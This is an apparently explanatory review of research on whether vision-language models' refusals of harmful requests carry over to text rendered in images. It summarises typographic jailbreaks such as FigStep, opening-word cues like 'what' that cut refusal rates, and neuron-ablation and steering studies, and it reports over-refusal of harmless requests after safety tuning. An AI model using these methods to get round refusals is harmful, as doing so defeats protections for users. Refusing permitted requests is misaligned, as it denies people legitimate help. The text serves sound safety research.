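# Whether refusals trained on rendered text carry over to new fonts, layouts and scripts

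## How models read and refuse text in images

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that accepts images as well as text. People send VLMs photographs of letters, screenshots of error messages and scans of forms, and expect them to act on the words in the image. Developers also train VLMs to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud. Much of that training has used typed text, and some has used images of text in one plain style. Researchers disagree about whether a refusal learned this way holds when the same request appears in another font, in handwriting, turned sideways or in another alphabet. The answer matters because anyone can change a font to try to get around a refusal.

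A typed request reaches the model as text, while a rendered request is the same wording drawn inside an image. The rendering style is everything about the drawing except its wording and language: font, size, colour, angle, layout and image quality.

### From a sentence to tokens

Language models work on tokens, small units that the model handles as lists of numbers (vectors). A program called a tokeniser cuts typed text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, mostly words and parts of words, and the model looks up the vector it learned for each piece in training. The word "invoice" always yields the same pieces and the same starting vectors, whatever font it is displayed in. The language of the text does affect how it is split. *See the Text* (2025) points out that these vocabularies favour languages with plenty of training text, and that other languages break into more pieces.

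An image takes a longer route than typed text. It passes through a vision encoder, a projector and the language model, as *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes. Google's open model Gemma 3 is the example here, with figures from *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026).

1. The encoder cuts an image of 896 by 896 pixels into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. That makes a grid of 64 by 64, or 4,096 patches, and the encoder computes a vector for each.
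2. Averaging over neighbouring patches shrinks the grid to 16 by 16, which leaves 256 vectors.
3. The projector converts those vectors to the width that the language model uses, and they enter the prompt as 256 visual tokens alongside any typed ones.

Each visual token therefore stands for a square 56 pixels on a side. With letters 20 pixels high, such a square holds roughly five letters on each of two lines, and its edges can cut through a word. Other models keep more detail. By the formula in *VTCBench* (2025), Qwen3-VL, an open model family from Alibaba, turns the same image into 784 tokens, each covering a square 32 pixels on a side. It also feeds features from three depths of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model, according to *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025).

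The same word in two fonts produces different pixels, so the language model receives different vectors. Whether it treats them alike depends on what the encoder and projector have learned. On ordinary questions, models often treat them similarly but seldom identically. *VISTA-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested more than thirty models on 1,500 questions, presented both as typed text and as text rendered in images. Accuracy was 1.6 percentage points lower with images for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 11.7 points lower for GPT-5.2.

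Models may also represent rendered words differently from typed ones. In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied commands that an attacker plants in a document, rather than refusals. They blocked Qwen3-VL-8B from drawing on chosen token positions and checked how this affected its obedience to the commands. A typed command acted through its own positions, while a rendered command also acted through visual tokens elsewhere on the page. The result comes from one fairly small model, but it gives some reason to doubt that whatever triggers a refusal of typed words must respond in the same way to rendered ones.

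### How a model learns to refuse

After its initial training on text, a language model does not reliably refuse harmful requests. Developers usually train it to do so by combining two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, they pair harmful requests with suitable refusals and train the model to give those refusals a higher probability. For a request x and a target response y, training lowers the average of −log p(y | x) over the examples. In preference training, they collect two answers to the same request, mark the better one, and train the model to favour it. Meta used both methods for its Llama 3 models and, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), also included "borderline" prompts in the training data, which resemble harmful requests but deserve an answer.

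Both methods reward particular responses to particular inputs, with no explicit term for harm, so they don't determine which feature of the input the model learns to rely on. It could rely on the request's meaning, or on its wording or the image's appearance if either coincided with refusal in the training examples.

The borderline prompts are there to limit over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests. Over-refusal can become severe when training neglects it. In *Safe in Its Own Words*, Yousaf, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned LLaVA-CoT, an open VLM that writes out its reasoning, on several safety datasets. Training on one of them, VLGuard, cut the average rate of harmful answers from 58.1% to 0.5%, but it raised over-refusal from 30.7% to 97.4% on harmless inputs that contained an alarming word or image, such as a basketball photograph with the instruction to shoot.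 Such a model would probably refuse harmful requests in many fonts, and a test without harmless requests would make this look like refusal that generalises well.

Early refusal training for VLMs used almost only typed text, partly because developers usually build a VLM by attaching an encoder to an existing language model, which has often already had refusal training. According to *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026), unsafe examples with images are also substantially harder to collect than unsafe text, so VLMs typically inherit their safety from the language model, with little dedicated training on images. Safety datasets with images now exist, however, and most modern VLMs have had some safety tuning (Sansoterra, Zheng and Kumar, 2026, *Seeing Through Conflicts*).

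### FigStep, and what can change in a picture of text

*FigStep*, by Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023, published at AAAI in 2025), is the best-known demonstration that refusals of typed questions might not carry over to images of text. Gong and colleagues wrote 500 harmful questions with GPT-4's help and put them to six open VLMs of the period, once as typed text and once as plain black lettering on a white image. On average, the models gave harmful answers to 44.8% of the questions when they were typed and 82.5% when they were shown as images. A question counted as a success if any of five attempts worked, which raises both figures. The method also changed the wording, so the gap does not measure the effect of rendering alone. A closer comparison on 50 questions kept the wording the same. When everything was typed, LLaVA-1.5 gave harmful answers to 60% of the questions and MiniGPT-4 to 30%.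 When the harmful part was in the image, the figures were 92% and 90%. The MiniGPT-4 result is more telling because the images got past the underlying Llama 2 model's refusal training even though it was still intact, since MiniGPT-4's developers had trained only the connection between the encoder and the language model.

Those numbers describe the models of 2023. Sansoterra and colleagues ran the same test on newer models before training them further, and measured 28.0% for Qwen3-VL-4B and 4.2% for Qwen3-VL-8B. They counted only answers that a judging model gave the worst of five scores, a stricter rule than the original one. Some models still have the weakness, however. On a subset of the FigStep questions, Yousaf and colleagues got harmful answers from LLaVA-CoT to 55.6% of typed requests and 70.1% of rendered ones. The typed requests came without an image, which switches off the model's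 multimodal reasoning mode, so part of the difference may come from that change rather than from the rendered text.

FigStep's standard image has a single, very legible look. Text in pictures varies a good deal more than that:

- The font may change, up to and including handwriting.
- The letters may shrink or grow, and the lines may run at an angle.
- The request may come in fragments, scattered over a page or over several images.
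- The language may change, or the script (the writing system), or both. Hindi in Latin letters changes the script and leaves the language alone.
- The request may sit inside a screenshot, among menus, buttons and other people's messages.

Gong and colleagues tested two of these variations on a small scale, using an automatic judge. Handwriting-style images cut the rate of harmful answers from 72% to 22% for MiniGPT-4, but only from 72% to 64% for LLaVA-1.5. The researchers attribute the difference to how well each model recognises text, and a drop caused by poor text recognition is not evidence that the model refused more often.

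A text style can be "unseen" in two senses. It can be unseen by the safety training, meaning that no refusal example had that look, or unseen by the model, meaning that the model met little or no such text at any stage of training and may be unable to read it. Many more styles are unseen in the first sense than in the second, because general training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. For example, the Qwen Team synthesised about 30 million samples to teach Qwen3-VL to read text in 29 additional languages. Learning to read a script does not by itself teach a model to refuse harmful requests written in it.

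Reading ability also varies by model and language. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) counted outright failures when models transcribed documents. Nearly all the models had very few in English, while the small model Gemma4-E2B failed on 29.6% of the Chinese documents. A fair test of whether refusal carries over therefore uses text that the model reads fluently in a style that no refusal example used, such as a decorative font. If the model cannot read the script, the test measures reading instead.

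### Refusing, complying and misreading

A model can respond to a harmful request in rendered text in three main ways. It may refuse, comply and give the harmful answer, or fail to recover the words. In the last case, a reading failure, it describes the picture, answers some other question or reports that the text is illegible.

Two rates summarise the results of most experiments. The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines, and the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. They need not add up to 100%, because some responses are neither refusals nor harmful answers. These include reading failures, as well as the safe redirections and harmless partial answers that OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training models to give instead of flat refusals. *MULTITRUST* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024),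 which turned harmful prompts into screenshot-style images, accordingly lists ASR and a refuse-to-answer rate as separate measures. Half-helpful answers also have to be classified, so *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) checks its automatic judge against human labels.

The refusal rate breaks down according to whether the model read the request:

P(refuse) = P(read) × P(refuse | read) + P(not read) × P(refuse | not read)

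The vertical bar means "given that". P(refuse | read) is the chance that the model refuses once it has recovered the words, and this is the term that bears on whether a refusal carries over to a new style. ASR alone is not enough to determine it, as an invented example shows. Suppose an experimenter renders the same 100 harmful requests in two styles, and the model neither refuses nor complies with any request it has not read.

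| Invented example, 100 requests per style | Style A | Style B |
|---|---|---|
| Read | 98 | 10 |
| Read and refused | 90 | 2 |
| Read and answered | 8 | 8 |
| Not read | 2 | 90 |
| ASR | 8% | 8% |
| Refusal rate | 90% | 2% |
| Refusal given reading | 92% | 20% |

The two styles have the same ASR, but the model refuses 90 of the 98 requests it reads in style A and only 2 of the 10 it reads in style B. Style B's low ASR is safety-by-failure, meaning that the model gives few harmful answers because it reads the text poorly, not because it refuses. If a later version read style B as well as style A and still refused only a fifth of what it read, it would give harmful answers to about 78 of the 100 requests.

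A model can give few harmful answers because it fails to understand the requests, as well as because it refuses them. CogVLM gave harmful answers to only 8.2% of typed questions, the lowest rate of the six models in the FigStep study. Gong and colleagues checked its replies by hand and found that it mostly had not understood the questions, and often complained that the image contained no such information. In *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes*, Balakrishnan and Mendapara (2026) sorted the replies that were not harmful answers into refusals, reading failures and others. With very small type, most of GPT-4o's were reading failures. Sansoterra and colleagues used a harder test, which includes mirrored text, and excluded requests the model failed to reconstruct from its attack success rate (ASR), reasoning that refusing a request without decoding it shows nothing about safety. Qwen3-VL-8B failed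 to reconstruct 21.0% of the requests and had an ASR of 24.3% on the rest. Over all the requests, its ASR is about 19%.

The invented example sets P(refuse | not read) to zero, but in real models it may be higher. A model may refuse an image because it recognised one alarming word, or because it has learned to refuse pictures of text more often in general. Scoring can also inflate the term. D'Incà and colleagues follow the common practice of counting a reply as a refusal if it matches a stock phrase such as "I am sorry", so an apology for being unable to read the image could be counted as a refusal.

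P(read) is awkward to measure too. The usual approach is to ask the model separately for a transcript, but reading comes in degrees, and a transcript with one wrong word may have lost the word that made the request harmful. Even a good transcript can overstate how fully a model took in a request when it was deciding how to respond. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) rendered ordinary test questions in a handwriting font and had two models transcribe a sample. The models got only 0.9% to 6.1% of the words wrong, yet handwriting reduced accuracy on the questions more than any other style in the study, and the transcription errors did not predict which questions the models got wrong.

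## The view that refusal follows meaning, whatever the typeface

One view is that refusals should carry over to any legible lettering, because a VLM reads a request before refusing it. Typed and visual tokens go through the same language model. Once that model has recovered the words of a rendered request, it represents them much as it would typed words, so what it learned about refusing typed requests applies. On this view, a font can matter only by making the words harder to read. A change of style may alter P(read) but should leave P(refuse | read) roughly unchanged.

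The argument relies heavily on a comparison with other skills. A VLM learns arithmetic and French mostly from typed text, and it can apply both to a photographed worksheet without separate training for each typeface, though with some loss of accuracy. Refusal also comes largely from training on typed text, so if it did not carry over to rendered words when other skills did, the difference would need an explanation.

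Researchers can test this view. If it is right, a model should refuse the same request at similar rates in plain type, in handwriting and on a poster, provided it can read all three. Disabling the parts of the model that make it refuse typed requests should also stop it from refusing rendered ones.

Some evidence supports the premise that models represent text and images in a common form. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) describes an experiment on Gemma 3 4B in which the experimenters took the model's internal vector for a word such as "Jupiter" and adjusted an image until its vector at the same layer pointed the same way. They then checked whether a second model recognised the planet in the image. They report alignment from the first layer onwards, although only animals were reliably recognisable without hints about the category. *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons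 for Inference?* (2026) reports that text-only models and VLMs share neurons used in reasoning, and that adjusting these neurons transfers reasoning ability from text-only models to VLMs. Neither result concerns pictures of words or refusal.

### Refusal rates for plain, handwritten and poster text

The most direct test comes from *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten VLMs with 2 to 32 billion parameters on 472 harmful requests. Its benchmark, VISAFE-EVAL, has 24 versions of each request, combining eight image conditions with three typed queries. Five of the image conditions were no image, a blank white square, random noise, an unrelated photograph and a picture of the harmful subject. In the other three, the image showed the request itself, in plain monospaced type, in a handwriting style or as a poster. The typed query was the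 harmful request, an unrelated harmless question, or a neutral instruction to list the steps of whatever activity the image showed. GPT-4o judged whether each response was a refusal.

When the typed query was the harmful request, the style of lettering made little difference to refusal rates, which varied by no more than about 4 percentage points within any one model. Gemma-4-31B refused 98.8% of requests with plain text and 98.9% with each of the other two styles. Qwen3-VL-2B varied most, from 88.1% for plain text to 92.1% for posters, but with 472 requests, sampling error alone could produce a difference of roughly that size.

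This is weaker support for the view than it looks, because the typed query was harmful too, so a model could have ignored the image and still refused. If refusal simply followed meaning, a second copy of a harmful request should not make refusal less likely. Yet in nine of the ten models, refusal was slightly lower when the image held a plain-text copy of the request than when it was blank, and in InternVL3.5-8B it fell from 91.2% to 81.8%. Perhaps some models treat words in an image as material to work on, which changes how they interpret the typed request, but the experiment can't establish that.

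The neutral query is a better test because the harmful content is only in the image. The table lists those results next to the refusal rates for the same requests typed without an image.

| Model | Typed request, no image | Plain rendered request, neutral query | Harmful picture, neutral query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7% | 78.8% | 62.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6% | 72.3% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0% | 95.1% | 89.2% |
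| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8% | 97.6% | 88.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 100.0% | 93.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5% | 93.9% | 50.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3% | 89.2% | 57.8% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 90.9% | 87.1% | 55.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 99.5% | 89.1% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2% | 61.7% | 10.4% |

Every model refused rendered requests more often than harmful pictures, by 6 to 51 points. Li and colleagues infer that the models read the words and that the words then triggered the refusal mechanism for text. The comparison with typed requests, in the first column, also supports the view. Seven of the ten models refused rendered requests at a rate within 5 points of their rate for typed ones. The other three refused rendered requests 12 to 18 points less often than typed ones.

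These figures may overstate refusal, because the judge's instructions count a generic non-answer as a refusal. A model that replied that it could see only writing and no activity may have been scored as refusing. Running the neutral query with a blank image would show how often that happens, but the published tables omit that combination. They also report the neutral query only for plain text, not for handwriting or posters. Those missing results would be the cleanest test of this view in the design, because the harm would be in the image alone and only the lettering would change.

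The choice of requests could also hide an effect of style. Li and colleagues started with 1,873 harmful requests, kept 992 after a quality check, and then kept only those that at least eight of the ten models refused in typed form. Suppose a model refuses whenever an internal signal s exceeds a threshold t, and a certain style lowers s by an amount d. The style then changes the outcome only for requests with s between t and t + d. Selecting requests that nearly every model refuses removes many that are near the threshold, so refusal rates could stay almost flat even if d were fairly large. Images seem able to shift such a signal. According to *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026), adding a blank image shifted the signal in three of five models before they had produced any of the answer. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions apply to requests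 that models already refuse firmly.

### Where lettering does make a difference

The tables do break down the results by style for the harmless typed question. Refusing this question is over-refusal, so a lower rate does not mean a less safe model. The figures measure how strongly harmful words in the background affect the response.

| Refusals of a harmless typed question | Unrelated photo | Plain text | Handwriting | Poster |
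|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 19.2% | 32.1% | 21.6% | 13.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 8.8% | 54.5% | 54.0% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 17.7% | 42.9% | 38.5% | 42.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 7.3% | 19.4% | 21.3% | 10.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.8% | 10.6% | 10.2% | 9.1% |

Posters led to fewer refusals than plain text in all ten models. The gap was largest in Gemma-4-31B, which refused about 150 of the 472 questions with plain text beside them and about 65 with a poster. That difference is far larger than sampling error would explain. Handwriting had no consistent effect. Seven models refused less often than with plain text, and three refused more often.

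Style therefore has an effect, but it is unclear which part of the process it affects. The posters had so little effect on Gemma that it refused more often when the image was an unrelated photograph. Gemma may have failed to read some of the posters, in which case only P(read) changed and the result is consistent with the view. Or it may have read them and given them less weight, as it might with an advertisement in the background of a photograph. Li and colleagues did not report how well the models read each style, so both explanations are possible.

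Qwen3.5-9B refused every plain rendered request when the neutral query pointed to the image, so it must have been able to read them, unless the judge counted non-answers as refusals. When the typed question had nothing to do with the image, the same words produced no more refusals than a random photograph. This behaviour is sensible, but it means the view needs more careful wording, because this model refuses requests it has been asked to act on, and harmful words that merely appear in an image may not count as such requests. A font or layout could therefore change the outcome even if every letter stayed legible, by making the text look like decoration or quotation instead of an instruction.

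### The search for safety neurons

Li and colleagues also searched the models for the neurons that cause refusals of typed requests. They used "neuron" to mean a single number the network computes at one place in one layer.

1. They gave each model harmful and harmless typed queries, from a pool of 900 of each kind, and recorded which ones it refused. A simple classifier then picked out the neurons whose activity differed most between refused harmful queries and answered harmless ones. This cut about a million candidates to roughly 2,000.
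2. They tested the leading candidates one at a time. On harmful queries, they replaced a neuron's activity with its average on harmless queries, and measured how far this lowered the probability that the response would open with the first word of a refusal. They compared the average drop, Δ, with the drops for 300 control neurons by computing Z = (Δ − mean of controls) / (standard deviation of controls), and kept neurons whose Z was too large to put down to chance.
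3. They held the confirmed neurons at their harmless averages, which is what "ablating" them means here, and ran the search again, up to three rounds in all. Other neurons can take over from disabled ones, and a single round would miss these backups.

The search found 48 to 130 text safety neurons per model, on average less than 0.01% of the total. Ablating them lowered the refusal rate by 9 to 33 points on held-out queries from the same sources. On queries from a different dataset, it lowered the rate by 2 to 21 points across all ten models.

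The researchers then repeated the search with 2,417 harmful pictures and as many harmless ones, each accompanied by the neutral query. They found between zero and nine neurons per model, even though they searched more of the network. In the eight models that had any, ablating them cut refusals of held-out pictures from the same collection by 3 to 40 points, usually a substantial drop. The effect did not transfer to the VISAFE-EVAL images, where changes in refusals ranged from a fall of 6.3 points to a rise of 3.7. The visual neurons were probably responding to recurring features of the pictures used in the search, while the text neurons have a more general role in refusal.

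The result that best supports this view comes from ablating the text neurons and then showing the models harmful pictures with the neutral query. Refusals fell by about 20 points on average. Ablating the visual neurons instead raised refusal in some models and lowered it in others. Refusal of harmful photographs therefore depends partly on neurons that the researchers found using typed text alone. Refusal of rendered words probably depends on them too, since rendered words are closer to typed text than photographs are.

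The claim that reading rendered words reactivates the text mechanism is surprising, but not impossible. It remains an inference from refusal rates, because the study doesn't report the experiment that would check it, which is to ablate the text neurons and then present a rendered request with the neutral query. The contrast between 48 to 130 neurons and zero to nine doesn't bear directly on rendered text either, because the visual search used mostly photographs.

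There is also some doubt about what the text neurons do. In Gemma-4-31B, ablating them reduced stock refusal phrases by 23.5 points on the second dataset, but actual refusals, as counted by GPT-4o, fell by only 2 points. The model mostly kept refusing in different wording. How much ablation affects the wording rather than the decision to refuse varies a good deal between models, and in several of them the decision clearly changed.

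Li and colleagues support the contrast with a second method, which removes whole directions from a model's internal activity instead of single neurons. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, removing five directions linked to harmful text cut refusals of typed requests by 5 points, and removing 100 cut them by only 7. For pictures, removing five directions cut refusals by 33 points, and removing fifty cut them by 53. They conclude that safety is compact for text and spread out for images. But most refusals of typed requests remained after the removal, so the early plateau could equally mean that the method missed much of what causes those refusals.

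*Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (Shi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared requests whose harm lay mainly in the image with requests whose harm lay mainly in the text, in ten languages. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the safety neurons for the two kinds of request overlapped by 70% to 80% within each language. Disabling safety neurons raised the attack success rate from 30.7% to 51.2% when the harm was mainly in the image and from 19.6% to 58.4% when it was mainly in the text. Disabling the same number of random neurons had no comparable effect. By contrast, Li and colleagues' search of the same model had found 92 text neurons and only three visual ones.

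The two studies define safety neurons differently, which probably accounts for much of the disagreement. Shi and colleagues took the top 3% of neurons in each layer, ranked by their activity and outgoing weight on harmful inputs, and discarded those that also ranked high on harmless inputs. They did not test each neuron's effect separately. Their requests also combined images with text, so some of the overlap may come from the wording. Both studies still fit the view, which requires only that models use some of the same mechanisms to process harm in text and harm in images.

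Changing the language may weaken this sharing more than changing the medium does. Shi and colleagues found overlaps of 55% to 60% between French, Spanish and German, but only about 30% to 40% between Chinese and the European languages. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) reports that text-only models have fewer safety neurons for languages with less training data and are less safe in those languages. A model that refuses a request across typefaces could therefore still refuse it less reliably in another language, even if it reads the text perfectly.

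The layer at which a model reads text may also matter. *Don't Look at the Numbers* (2026) describes earlier work that located text reading in the early layers of Phi-4 and InternVL but in the middle layers of Qwen3-VL. Shi and colleagues found that safety neurons in Qwen3-VL-8B were most numerous between layers 20 and 30. That order fits the view, since the words have to be available before the safety neurons can respond to them. A style that delayed reading until later layers could in principle make the words available too late for some of those neurons, but these studies didn't test this.

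### Refusal directions taken from typed text

Another line of work treats refusal as a direction in the model's internal activity. Researchers collect the hidden state h, the list of numbers that the model holds at the last input token, for many typed requests. They average it over the requests the model refused, average it again over those it answered, and subtract:

d = mean(h, refused) − mean(h, answered)

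Earlier work on text-only models showed that suppressing this direction removes refusals. D'Incà and colleagues asked whether a direction computed from typed text alone could strengthen a VLM's refusals of harmful images. In their first test they asked three models to caption harmful and harmless pictures while amplifying whatever part of h lay along d:

h′ = h + α⟨h, d⟩d

Here d has length one, ⟨h, d⟩ is the component of h along d, and α sets the strength. In most layers, the models then refused harmful images more often than harmless ones, so a direction learned from text carries some information about harm in images.

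At one layer of Gemma 3, the amplified model also refused 96.4% of the harmless pictures. Pictures pushed the model's activity along the refusal direction regardless of their content. The full method, MARS, corrects for this by averaging the activity produced by randomly coloured images with no content and subtracting that average from h. It also chooses a suitable layer and steers only when the corrected activity points towards refusal. With MARS, Qwen3-VL-8B refused to caption 78.5% of harmful pictures and 2.2% of harmless ones, compared with 14.2% and 0.1% without steering. Without the correction, Molmo2 refused 99.2% of harmless pictures.

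This finding partly supports the view that refusal follows meaning. The models had a usable signal of harm, in a form shared with text, but without amplification they captioned most of the harmful pictures. A shared representation evidently does not guarantee the same behaviour. However, a request to caption a harmful picture is milder than a request for instructions, so one might not expect the models to refuse it.

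D'Incà and colleagues found the same gap with more pointed requests. They used HADES, a benchmark of harmful pictures containing short written cues, and compared an openly harmful typed prompt with a neutral one that left the harmful content to the image. Refusals fell from 94.7% to 62.0% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 76.6% to 16.7% for InternVL3.5-8B. In VISAFE-EVAL, the same models refused 95.1% and 89.2% of plain rendered requests under a similar neutral query. The figures are not strictly comparable, because one study identified refusals by stock phrases and the other used a judge. But a plausible reason for the contrast is that VISAFE-EVAL wrote out the whole request, while HADES required the model to infer it from a cue and a picture. If so, refusal depends on how explicitly the image states the request, and is more likely when the request is written out in full.

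Text and image directions also overlap in other models. *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (Yin, Bodin and colleagues, 2026) measured how adding an image shifts the internal activity of five VLMs, at three layers in each, and compared that shift with a refusal direction computed from typed text. The cosine between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was positive in all 15 cases and averaged 0.35. That is far above chance in spaces with thousands of dimensions, but the overlap is modest. At a cosine of 0.35, about 12% (0.35 squared) of one direction's squared length lies along the other.

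Harmless and harmful images moved the models in nearly the same direction, so the shift depended more on the presence of an image than on its content. Yin and colleagues found that when an image was present, LLaVA-1.5-7B refused only 15.9% of the requests it had refused in typed form. Subtracting the shift raised refusals to 61.9%, while subtracting a random vector of the same size had no effect. These figures count stock refusal phrases at the start of the response, and much of the apparent drop was a change in how the models phrased their refusals. When a language model judged the responses instead, refusal with an image was above 80% even before the shift was subtracted, and the average gain from subtracting it across the five models shrank from 41 points to 8.

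None of this work varied the lettering. It suggests that adding any image can disturb refusal along a direction common to many images. If so, switching from typed text to an image might affect refusal more than switching fonts.

### Narrowing the gap between image and text

If refusals fail because image tokens are unfamiliar to the language model, making them more like text tokens should help. Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, tested this idea on LLaVA-1.5 and similar models. They first measured the "modality gap", the difference in average and spread between a model's image tokens and its text tokens at every layer. Models with a larger gap gave more harmful answers. The correlation was 0.71 for the gap after fine-tuning and 0.78 for the gap after pretraining, the earlier stage when a model learns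 to connect images with captions.

Those correlations rest on about five closely related models. With so few, a correlation as strong as 0.71 would occur nearly one time in five even if the gap and safety were unrelated. The harmful requests were also typed and paired with a related photograph, so the result concerns how images disturb the refusal of typed words.

The researchers' training experiment is stronger evidence, because it changes the gap and observes the result. Their method, ReGap, adds a penalty to the pretraining objective:

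total loss = caption loss + α × (average squared distance between image and text tokens)

The weight α keeps the penalty from outweighing the captioning task. The training uses no safety examples. On typed harmful requests paired with matching photographs, LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate of harmful answers fell from 68.3% to 52.0%. Bringing image tokens closer to text therefore seems to preserve some of the refusal the language model had already learned.

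Yang and colleagues got mixed results when they tried ReGap on rendered requests. LLaVA's rate of harmful answers on FigStep barely moved, from 59.0% to 58.8%, while the rate for ShareGPT4V, which has the same architecture but different training data, fell from 46.9% to 35.1%. If a general mismatch between image and text tokens were the main reason FigStep works, LLaVA should have improved too. Better reading is unlikely to have masked an improvement, since LLaVA's accuracy on questions about text in photographs fell slightly, from 58.2% to 55.6%. The gap between image and text tokens is also an average over a model's images and captions, so it doesn't show whether a poster is further than an image of plain type from the same words entered as text.

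## The view that refusal training learns surface cues

The opposing view is that refusal training often teaches a model to react to surface cues, which are features such as a phrase or visual style that predict refusal in the training examples but don't make a request harmful. Safety training sets are often small and uniform, and one stock refusal is an acceptable answer to every harmful request in them. If most of the harmful requests open with the same word or appear in the same typeface, a model can score well by refusing whenever it sees that word or typeface. A test set from the same source will have the same pattern, so it will not expose the problem.

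*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) reports that language models learned to answer harmful prompts with one fixed refusal, almost word for word, within about 100 training steps, and that they also did this on prompts kept out of training. They learned a fixed sentence unrelated to refusal about as quickly. The speed doesn't show what triggers the refusal, but because refusals are so easy to learn, a near-perfect fit is poor evidence that a model has learned to recognise harm.

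Refusals learned this way can fail when a request takes an unfamiliar form. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, trained a text-only Llama model on direct refusals. Even 800 harmful examples were enough to teach it to refuse plainly worded requests, but not requests in disguised forms, such as the past tense or a cipher. When the researchers took the safest of 128 sampled answers, the attack success rate on the disguised requests fell by 60% on average. They conclude that the model had the relevant knowledge but that refusal training did not make it use that knowledge reliably. The 128-sample test is easy to pass, however, because a model that refused only 2% of the time would produce at least one refusal in 128 tries more than nine times out of ten.

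*Modal Aphasia* (2025) gives a simpler example from image generation. Models trained to refuse requests for pictures of feet usually refused when the prompt contained the word "feet", but only one model ever refused when the prompt used a rare expression for the same thing.

### Opening words in safety data

*Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence for surface cues in VLMs. The researchers counted the opening words of requests in two safety datasets. In VLGuard, "what" opened more than 80% of the harmless requests, and "share" opened only harmful ones. In SPA-VL, which pairs each question with a preferred and a rejected answer, "what" was the usual opening and "please" was rare.

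They then tested LLaVA-1.5 after fine-tuning on VLGuard, with the safety data either mixed into the model's general training or added after it. They reworded each harmful request three times to open with "what" and each harmless request once to open with "share". A harmful answer to any of the three rewordings counted as a success.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Harmful answers, original wording | Harmful answers, "what" | Refusals of harmless requests, original wording | Refusals of harmless requests, "share" |
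|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety fine-tuning | 64.3% | 90.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Mixed fine-tuning | 0.2% | 55.0% | 4.5% | 91.8% |
| Later fine-tuning | 0.2% | 46.8% | 2.7% | 90.8% |
| Unlearning (NPO) | 2.5% | 12.9% | 2.5% | 11.7% |
| Unlearning (RMU) | 1.3% | 10.2% | 1.3% | 7.6% |

A single rewording lowered the mixed model's refusal rate from 99.8% to 70.1%, and the model gave harmful answers to 24.7% of the harmful requests. The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 was about as sensitive to rewording.

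The opening word itself seems to be responsible. Rewordings without "what" had little effect. Replacing "what" with a blank placeholder made a refusal much more likely, and blanking out "share" made one less likely. The most persuasive comparison is with a model trained on SPA-VL, which has different word frequencies. Opening harmless requests with "what" raised that model's refusals from about 39% to 79%, and opening harmful requests with "please" raised its harmful answers from about 12% to nearly 30%. If "what" only made a request sound more innocent, it should not have made this model refuse more.

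The rates of harmful answers that Chen and colleagues report are probably too high. They counted a response as harmful if it was not a refusal and a judging model found it relevant to the question. The judge's instructions concerned detail and clarity, so a safe answer on the right topic would have counted as harmful. One rewording raised LLaVA's rate from 64.3% to 74.4% even without safety fine-tuning, which suggests that part of the increase is unrelated to refusal training. The changes in refusal rates are more reliable because they don't depend on that judge.

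Chen and colleagues blame the refusal labels in ordinary fine-tuning, and propose machine unlearning as an alternative that needs no such labels. One of their methods, RMU, takes the vector M(x) that the model computes internally for a harmful example and pushes it towards a random vector v:

loss = average of ‖M(x) − c·v‖²

The constant c sets the size of the random vector. The other method, NPO, makes the model less likely to reproduce harmful examples than it was before unlearning. Both methods add a term that preserves normal behaviour on harmless data.

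The unlearned models were much less sensitive to the opening word, but they often gave irrelevant answers instead of refusing. On the original harmful requests, the RMU model refused 4.8% and gave irrelevant answers to 94.0%. The NPO model refused 51.1% and gave irrelevant answers to 46.4%. Much of their apparent safety came from failing to answer properly, so these results are weak evidence about how to make refusals generalise. The over-refusal figures may also make these models look more useful than they are, because an irrelevant answer to a harmless request does not count as a refusal. Such answers were probably uncommon on ordinary questions, since RMU lowered accuracy on a standard picture-question test only from 78.5% to 77.0%.

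### From wording to fonts

All of these cues are in the typed wording. When Chen and colleagues added noise, blur or colour changes to the images, the results hardly changed, and the mixed model still gave harmful answers to 54% to 55% of the "what" requests. A model that reacts to typed words would behave this way, so the result does not show how the model would respond to a harmful request drawn in a new font.

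The researchers also tried FigStep, where the harmful question is in the image. Neither fine-tuned model gave harmful answers at first, but the "what" rewording raised the rates of harmful answers to 20% and 28%. Wording cues may therefore affect rendered requests too. But the test was small, probably about 50 questions, and the researchers do not specify whether the new wording was typed or rendered.

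The result extends to fonts and layouts only under further assumptions. The look of the text must have correlated with refusal in the safety data, and the language model must receive information about it. Training must also have made the model rely on the look even though it could read the words.

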